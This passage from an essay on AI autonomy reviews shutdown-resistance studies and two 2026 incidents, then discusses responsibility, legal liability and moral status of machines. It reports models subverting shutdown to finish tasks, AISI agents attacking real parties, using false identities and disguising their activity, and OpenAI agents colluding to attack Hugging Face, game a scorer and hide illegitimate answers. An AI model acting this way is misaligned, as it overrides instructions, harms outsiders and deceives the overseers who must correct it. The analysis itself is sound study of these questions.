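Palisade's own attempts at clarity worked less well. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* tested increasingly firm instructions, the firmest of which ended "This should take priority over literally any other instruction". Resistance fell but did not disappear. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's wording in their own environment, they also found it less effective than theirs. They see this as further evidence of how sensitive models are to wording. But the result is also awkward for them, because an instruction that takes priority over literally any other is hard to call ambiguous.

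Palisade's later tests covered thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports that several models, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, sometimes subverted the shutdown to finish a simple task. Models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers put their instructions, than when it came from the user. A model that weighed instructions by the authority behind them would presumably be more likely to obey the system prompt. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) says that most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models could well count as evidence against widespread resistance.

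Both sides now largely agree that the models were trying to finish their task, not to survive. But a model that understood an order and went against it still chose to violate it, whatever its reason. Someone who ignores an order to leave a burning office because she wants to finish a report has disobeyed just as much as if she had ignored it out of spite. With the clearest wording, Gemini 2.5 Pro never knowingly disobeyed, though some of Palisade's models apparently did in a minority of settings.

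### Two incidents in the summer of 2026

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was comparing seven models on cybersecurity challenges when its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

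In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. A human reviewer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real harm.

It is unclear whether the agents represented a norm against this. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and had not told them to leave outsiders alone, because it did not think models with safety training needed that instruction. When somebody challenged the agent in public, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless, which suggests that it expected people to object. But an agent that believed this was all part of the exercise might do the same, and AISI cannot yet say when the agents understood that their targets were real.

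The agents could have kept to the rules. AISI had misconfigured some of the prompts, so that an agent wrongly concluded that it could not solve the challenge within the rules, but even an agent with an impossible challenge could have given up. In other runs, agents went out of bounds although they had the instructions they needed for the intended solution. Nobody varied the stakes or clarified the instructions, so the incident provides no results for those two tests. Most of the 19 actions also came from one sustained effort by one agent, which makes them much weaker evidence than 19 separate decisions would be.

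The incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, involved far more agents. In July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on a cybersecurity test that required each to break into a practice program through one specified weakness. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and some 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 records of what the agents did and wrote.

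Among 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 expressed an interest in how the test was scored, 89 in finding solutions or other agents' past attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. An agent could have several reasons for joining. For about 60, the main one seemed to be understanding the scoring. The agents aimed to make the scorer accept answers they had not obtained in the permitted way.

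The agents are unlikely to have misunderstood the task. The instructions made clear that an agent could use only the specified weakness and would fail if it used any other route. In the sample that Wijk and colleagues checked, agents often wrote that what they were doing was unintended, and none concluded that the attack was part of the task. One noted that the user had authorised only the practice program. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

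The agent was right that its task might be impossible. The test's makers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the practice programs could not be broken into as specified. Some agents therefore could not succeed, but they could still have obeyed their instructions by reporting that they had failed. At least one agent called the activity malicious and decided to stay out of it. Of the 533 agents already exchanging messages when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in.

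The violations also seem to have depended on what was at stake. One agent dropped a plan to tamper with the scoring because it put the chance of any benefit below 5 per cent and the risk of spoiling its own result at perhaps more than 20. N makes the same kind of calculation at the kerb. Another agent decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, although it kept using access it should not have had. When one agent proposed writing to a real person to ask for data, a second objected that this would be manipulative, and the first dropped the idea. Wijk and colleagues found that such scruples rarely limited what agents did.

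Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the answers the test required, but they did not submit them right away because they wrongly believed the scorer would check how each agent had obtained its answer. They spent days looking for ways to make the answers appear legitimate, which an agent that did not represent the rule would have had no reason to do. But they were trying only to avoid detection by the scorer, so they resembled the version of N that counts expected fines and would cross on every delivery if the police removed their camera.

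Some of the agents may instead have believed they were following instructions, since those that reached the shared messages received requests and assignments from other agents. An OpenAI researcher mentioned that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases. An agent that joined for this reason would have faced conflicting orders, much as Gemini 2.5 Pro did. However, only 25 of the 100 cited an assignment or a division of labour.

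### Which cases pass

The table compares the five cases on the four tests. The Hugging Face agents come closest to passing all four, though only a few showed any sign of responding to the stakes.

| Case | Represented the norm | Could have complied | Varied with stakes or penalty | Persisted under clear instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 cheating on METR's task | Yes, at least when asked | Yes | No sign of it | Yes |
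| Models in Anthropic's simulated companies | Apparently | Yes | Probably | In part |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and shutdown | Yes, when warned | Yes | Only when shutdown cost it the task | No |
| Agents in AISI's runs | Unclear | Yes | Not tested | Not tested |
| Agents in the Hugging Face attack | Yes | Yes | In a few cases | Yes |

### The comparison with signing chimpanzees

In the 1970s, psychologists taught chimpanzees to sign and reported that they were learning a language. Herbert Terrace, who ran one of these projects with a chimpanzee called Nim, concluded in 1979 that much of Nim's signing copied his teachers or followed their prompts. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its makers would reject, repeats three mistakes from the chimpanzee research: attributing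 human traits too readily, relying too much on anecdote and description, and lacking a strong theory of what is being studied.

The shutdown dispute supports their first point. Readers attributed behaviour to a wish to survive when it came from an unfinished maths exercise. *Why Did My Model Do That?* gives another example, in which researchers found that the model DeepSeek R1 had been deceptive because it was staying consistent with earlier behaviour they had made up for it. A striking transcript can suggest a motive that disappears when someone changes one line of the set-up.

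Part of the reply is that experimenters can change that line. Nobody could repeat the same morning with Nim 1,000 times with a different teacher, but Rajamanoharan and Nanda did something very similar with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their work shows the rigour that Summerfield and colleagues ask for, and its results went against the more dramatic reading. METR's reminders to o3 were a similar check on a smaller scale, and those results favoured the more dramatic reading. Confusion may not fully explain o3's conduct around shutdown either. *Why Did My Model Do That?* is less confident about its results for o3 than for DeepSeek R1, because o3's full chain of thought was not available to read.

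A chosen violation also requires less than scheming does. N breaks the traffic rule knowingly, but it hides nothing and pursues no goal that its makers would reject. Someone could accept all of Summerfield and colleagues' doubts about scheming and still think that o3 knew it was cheating.

Summerfield and colleagues published their critique a year before the incidents of 2026, which are harder to dismiss as products of a leading experiment. Neither AISI, where they worked, nor OpenAI had set out to provoke an attack on outsiders. But each incident is still an anecdote, with no control group. The evidence about motives in the Hugging Face attack has a further weakness, because Wijk and colleagues had far too much text to read and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to sort the agents' reasons, with no time to check the sorting carefully. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models that had taken part, and they found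 that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about.

Rerunning the agents with a lighter or heavier penalty for leaving the permitted route would give much better evidence. METR has called for inquiries of this kind, which, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, should examine whether an agent would have behaved even worse in other circumstances and whether particular training runs had reinforced its behaviour. For the Hugging Face attack, such tests would require access to the unreleased model behind about 95 per cent of the agents. Wijk and colleagues could not query it because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and closed off access even for its own researchers.

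## What the choice of marker decides about responsibility and moral status

Suppose an inquiry proved that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had chosen to break their rules. Hugging Face would still want to know who should pay for any damage. OpenAI would have to decide how closely to watch its next agents, and someone might ask whether OpenAI had wronged the old agents by deactivating their model. The proof would help more with some of these questions than with others. Part of the disagreement about markers arises because people who talk about autonomy need evidence for different questions. A lawyer may be looking for someone to sue, while a philosopher may be asking what deserves moral concern.

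### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argues that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody can justly be held responsible. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely among suitable alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by describing what the machine will do. The operator is then responsible for the results if the machine works as described, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. For example, a man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is responsible.

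A learning machine changes its own rules while people are using it. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so she misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had adjusted its settings since leaving the factory. Engineers also could not have removed all such errors beforehand, because the system learns by trial and error. Matthias thinks that we cannot do without machines like this and that the responsibility gap will therefore widen.

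However, people can often foresee a risk without foreseeing the specific event. Suppose a company runs 200 delivery robots that learn, each making 50 crossings a day, and in tests they had one collision in every 50,000 crossings. The company cannot say which robot will hit which pedestrian, but it can expect a collision about every five days, and it controls whether the robots go on the street.

Matthias dismisses such figures because they do not guarantee that a machine will avoid errors. But responsibility doesn't require a guarantee. We blame someone who drives through a village at twice the speed limit, even though she cannot know whom she will hit. In one of Matthias's own examples, a program that looks for lung cancer in rural clinics, the programmer also made a choice about risk, accepting more false alarms to make missed cancers very unlikely. Nobody foresees a particular false alarm,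 but we can still ask somebody to justify that choice.

Matthias allows that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings. The remaining gap is narrower than his examples suggest. It covers harm that occurs even though the makers tested the machine carefully, disclosed its risks and had good reason to sell it. According to The Irish Times (2023), he has since said that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, which suggests he thinks people can do something about it.

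### Why the machine does not inherit the blame

Unpredictability can reduce the makers' responsibility, but only if they could not reasonably have found out what the machine would do. An engineer who never tested N on wet roads cannot excuse herself by saying its skid surprised her. The relevant observer is therefore a careful maker at the time of release, not a bystander or the ideal observer.

Robot C's makers have no such excuse, even though nobody can predict its crossings, because they chose to let chance decide them. A man who throws bricks off a roof with his eyes shut can't predict where they will land either, but that is no defence if one hits somebody.

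Even when the makers do have an excuse, their responsibility does not pass to the machine. Matthias describes a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, neither the technician nor anyone else is responsible, and the vehicle certainly isn't. By Matthias's own principle, a machine would have to know the relevant facts and decide freely to be responsible, and being hard to predict is not evidence that it does either. He says the responsibility gap concerns the human side of the relationship.

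Matthias later also considered whether machines themselves could be responsible. His 2009 work *From coder to creator* proposed five criteria for a purely legal kind of responsibility, which he hoped would avoid disputes about whether machines have minds. Giving a machine this status requires a reason beyond the fact that its makers did not foresee what it did.

An article on AIhub warns, as Johnson and Verdicchio do, against overlooking the people behind a machine, and adds that the phrase "autonomous behavior" can end an inquiry too early. But the article goes too far in treating everything a system decides as carrying out objectives that people chose. Nobody chose the objective of the robot that learned to head for ramps, though its makers may still be at fault for how they trained it.

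### Defective products and careless machines

Dyrkolbotn and colleagues draw a legal consequence from their distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agents. If a machine cannot violate an expectation while it is working properly, a violation is evidence of a defect. Product liability law already makes producers pay for defects. If P rolled across the road on a red light and hit a cyclist, a court would not need to examine P's reasoning.

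A machine that decides for itself how to comply is harder to judge, because a bad result no longer proves that it is defective. Its makers can promise only that it will always take certain things into account. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues therefore think the law should move towards a standard of due care, applied directly to the machine's behaviour. A court would ask whether the machine had a good excuse, much as it might for an ambulance driver who went through a red light.

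Suppose N crosses with urgent medicine and hits the cyclist. Under this standard, the court would ask whether N had checked for cyclists and whether the patient's need justified the risk. N has no money, so somebody else would have to pay. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues suggest that the blame might lie with the company that supplied the ethical reasoning component, or with the agent as a proxy for several stakeholders. In many legal systems, employers already pay for harm caused by careless employees, so a court could judge the machine's conduct and still order a company to pay.

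A simpler solution is strict liability, under which someone pays for the harm even if nobody was careless. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues accept that this might work legally. They worry that it would discourage companies from building machines that reason about ethics, and that a company that pays automatically would have little reason to reveal what went wrong, though the cyclist might reasonably care more about prompt payment.

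Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, doubts that AI agents require a fundamental overhaul of tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm. Courts already handle uncertain causes in medical malpractice cases, where nobody may know whether better treatment would have saved the patient. Herbosch also argues that inadequate training data should count as a manufacturing defect. That would cover the robot that headed for ramps, without anyone having to decide whether it chose to. It would help less with a well-trained robot that faced a real conflict between a patient's life and a cyclist's safety, because its training data may not be inadequate.

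In Europe, liability may depend more on the kind of damage than on the kind of agent. Askeland (2025), in *Basis of Liability for Damage to Property Caused by Artificial Intelligence*, explains that the European Union's revised product liability directive covers AI software. Norway will therefore probably keep its rule on defects for personal injuries, but the basis of liability for property damage that affects a business is unclear. If N broke a pedestrian's leg, the clearer rule would apply, but the law would be less certain if N crashed into a shop's refrigerators, even though it had weighed the traffic rule in the same way.

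Lawmakers could also make a machine legally responsible without first settling whether it governs itself. The legal scholar Waltermann calls it a misconception that AI systems cannot or should not be legally responsible because they are not "real agents". Companies can already owe damages in their own name without anyone having to show that they deliberate as people do. Waltermann also rejects the objection that other people would then escape responsibility by hiding behind the AI. Whether they could presumably depends on how the law is written. If a robot were the only party liable for its accidents and owned nothing, its manufacturer could use it to avoid paying damages.

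### How much a responsible agent must be able to do

Moral responsibility is harder to assign by decree, and philosophers differ widely on how demanding the standard for it should be. In *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, Gogoshin (2021) sets a standard low enough for some robots to meet. Gogoshin starts from P. F. Strawson's idea that responsible agents are fitting targets for practices such as praise, blame and resentment, then examines what those practices require.

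Suppose a man promises to help a friend move house but stays in a bar to watch the end of a match. His friend's resentment hurts, so he turns up next time. He may come only to avoid being resented again, but his friend cannot see his motives and will probably be satisfied. We also seldom ask people why they behaved well. Gogoshin concludes that our practices of holding people responsible reflect and encourage reliable conformity to moral norms, whatever the person's reasons. On this view, a robot that reliably conformed would be a responsible agent, though it would fall short of moral autonomy, which requires acting for the moral reason itself.

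This almost reverses the norm-violation view. A machine qualifies if it can reliably keep to norms, even if it is unable to break them. P would not qualify, because obeying one traffic rule falls far short of reliable moral conduct. A robot with thousands of well-chosen limits might qualify if engineers could write moral norms into a program, but Gogoshin leaves the question of whether they could to others.

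Gogoshin holds that adults who consistently break moral norms lack the capacity that makes someone responsible. Awkwardly, this seems to excuse an experienced fraudster who knows exactly what he is doing. In practice, we also pay more attention to inner causes than the argument suggests. People stop resenting a driver when they learn that she had a stroke at the wheel, even though the car did the same damage. Gogoshin grants that we look harder at motives after wrongdoing, but replies that we don't look very far and that people explain themselves unreliably.

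Blaming a robot would also be unsatisfying, because it cannot feel guilt and nobody can really forgive it. Gogoshin accepts that this could cause serious social problems, but distinguishes being responsible from being someone it makes sense to blame. "Alternative accountability structures", meaning institutions that act for wrongdoers who cannot make amends, could partly address these problems. Gogoshin thinks we need them anyway for some people, such as those struggling with addiction. For delivery robots, such an institution might compensate the cyclist, explain the accident and have the robot retrained.

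Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, asks for much more. On her account, a moral agent can act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does, which takes four capacities:

- It acts intentionally, from states such as beliefs, desires and intentions.
- It has moral concepts and can apply them in sophisticated ways.
- It responds to moral reasons. It notices, for example, that a short cut would injure a bystander, treats this as a reason against taking it, and would choose differently if the facts were different.
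- It has moral understanding, which includes being able to explain why something is wrong and to work out what follows in a similar case.

N does badly on this list because it could not explain why crossing on red is wrong or apply the same concern to parking across a wheelchair ramp. Robot S understands the purpose of traffic rules, so it would come much closer to meeting the list, even though it is predictable and never acts against its own conclusions. Semler's standard therefore requires a demanding kind of deliberation, but it does not require unpredictability or a real chance of doing wrong.

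Semler's main claim is that none of the four capacities requires phenomenal consciousness. An agent is phenomenally conscious if there is something it feels like to be that agent. Semler imagines a being that behaves exactly like a human but feels nothing. It has harmed someone, can explain why that was wrong, and offers compensation. She sees no good reason to deny that it is responsible. The philosopher Carissa Véliz objects that a competent moral agent needs some sense of what pleasure and pain are. Semler replies that people who have never been refugees can understand why a refugee's situation matters morally. As she admits, her examples involve people who have had other feelings, so they do not show that a being with no feelings could understand.

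Hakli and Mäkelä would still object to any such robot's history, since engineers would have supplied its values. Semler's four capacities concern what an agent can do now, so she would need a separate answer to that objection.

In her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) distinguishes agents whose actions can be morally wrong from agents who are responsible for their actions. If a machine were only the first kind of agent, it could do wrong without anyone being responsible, and she thinks this explains some genuine responsibility gaps. She argues that existing language models and other learning systems are neither kind of agent, because they lack mental states and have very little moral competence.

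She submitted the thesis in January 2025, before the attack on Hugging Face. The agent that called the attack out of scope and carried on did at least apply a norm to its own conduct. But knowing what a user has authorised is different from understanding why breaking into a stranger's computers is wrong. The agents that cited ethical reasons for holding back are better evidence of moral competence, though they were rare and may not have held back for the reasons they wrote.

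### Whether agency earns moral consideration

A moral patient is a being whose interests count for their own sake. Newborn babies are moral patients but not moral agents, because we owe them care but cannot blame them for anything. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024) argue that AI systems might become moral patients through either consciousness or "robust agency". The second route depends on two premises, that robust agency is enough to make something a moral patient and that some AI systems may soon plan and reason in ways that amount to it. They claim only that this is a realistic possibility.

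One account distinguishes three levels of agency. An intentional agent pursues goals using its beliefs, desires and intentions. A reflective agent can also accept or reject those states, as when a smoker wishes that she did not want to smoke. A rational agent can also assess whether they are justified and revise them accordingly. The upper levels resemble what Frankfurt and Korsgaard require for self-government, so deliberation about means would not take a machine far up the scale.

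On a generous reading, the lowest level looks too easy to reach. If a BDI program's stored beliefs and desires were enough for moral status, the robot carrying medicine towards a closed footbridge would deserve moral concern when its plan failed. A defender must either require more than stored lists for a machine to have desires, or rely on the higher levels.

The best support for the agency route comes from the view that a person's life goes well when she gets what she wants, whether or not she feels the benefit. Suppose a woman wants a faithful husband, but hers is unfaithful and she never suspects it. Many people think her life is worse for it, although she feels no different. If frustrated desires can harm someone without causing any bad experience, a machine with real desires might have interests too.

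A forum reply, *Short response to Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, finds this route unconvincing without consciousness. Welfare usually presupposes that things can go better or worse for the being itself, and the writer cannot see how a frustrated goal could be bad for a system that experiences nothing. The case of the deceived wife suggests that a conscious person can be harmed without feeling it, but leaves open whether a being with no feelings can be harmed at all. Semler's refugee example has the same limitation.

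Formosa and colleagues also hold that moral patients must be conscious, although they allow that a future machine might have a limited form of moral agency without consciousness. Semler leaves open whether patients must be conscious but also notes that a machine could be a moral agent without being a patient. Such a machine would have duties to us, while we would have none to it for its own sake. This would not be unfair to the machine if having interests requires consciousness, because the machine would then have no interests.

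In 1789 Jeremy Bentham argued that what matters morally about animals is whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason. On his view, none of the three markers determines moral status. A mouse in a trap deserves concern because it can suffer, even if its behaviour is simple and predictable. A chess program can't suffer, so its ability to plan gives it no claim to concern.

People will probably have to make many of the decisions that depend on this dispute before it is settled. Long and colleagues recommend that companies acknowledge the issue, assess their systems for signs of consciousness and robust agency, and prepare policies. These steps take fairly little effort, so a modest chance that a system has interests may justify them. Letting a hospital's delivery robot refuse to work would require much stronger evidence, since patients would suffer if the evidence were misleading.

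### What a supervisor needs to know

Someone who supervises a machine needs to know what it may do next and whether she can stop it in time, but she doesn't need to decide whether it deserves blame or has interests. If she can't predict what it will do, she therefore has good reason to supervise it more closely, even if its engineers could have predicted everything. The amount of harm the machine can do also matters, and Dung's dimension of efficacy captures this better than any of the markers.

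Matthias points out that nobody can supervise a machine that knows more than its operator, such as a diagnostic program in a village without a specialist, or one that works too fast to check, such as the controller of 16 lifts in a 90-floor tower. People have to restrict beforehand what such machines can do. A machine that can violate norms needs barriers as well as instructions, since it may understand an instruction and disregard it.

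Semler argues in her thesis that it is wrong to delegate moral decisions to current AI systems even if their answers are accurate, because what should have been a moral action becomes mere behaviour. This is plausible for a judge passing sentence, who owes the defendant a decision that somebody takes responsibility for. It is harder to accept for an emergency service whose program would send ambulances to the right patients more often than its staff do.

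The table sets out what each marker contributes to each purpose.

| Purpose | Deliberation before acting | Capacity to violate a norm | Unpredictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning blame | Matters if the machine weighs moral reasons, because comparing routes shows no grasp of right and wrong | Helps to separate a choice from a fault, but a machine may break a rule without understanding why it matters | May excuse makers who took care, but gives no reason to blame the machine |
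| Legal liability | Matters under a due-care standard, because a court would ask what the machine took into account | Separates defects from careless decisions on Dyrkolbotn and colleagues' proposal, though strict liability would ignore the difference | Matters where liability depends on what a careful maker could have foreseen |
| Moral consideration | Supports the agency route if the machine can assess its own aims, but is irrelevant if only sentience counts | Says little, because a newborn baby cannot knowingly break a rule and still has interests | Says nothing, because a random draw has no interests |
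| Supervision | Matters because a machine that compares options may find a way round a safeguard | Matters because instructions alone may not restrain the machine | Matters most when the supervisor cannot foresee a harmful action in time to stop it |
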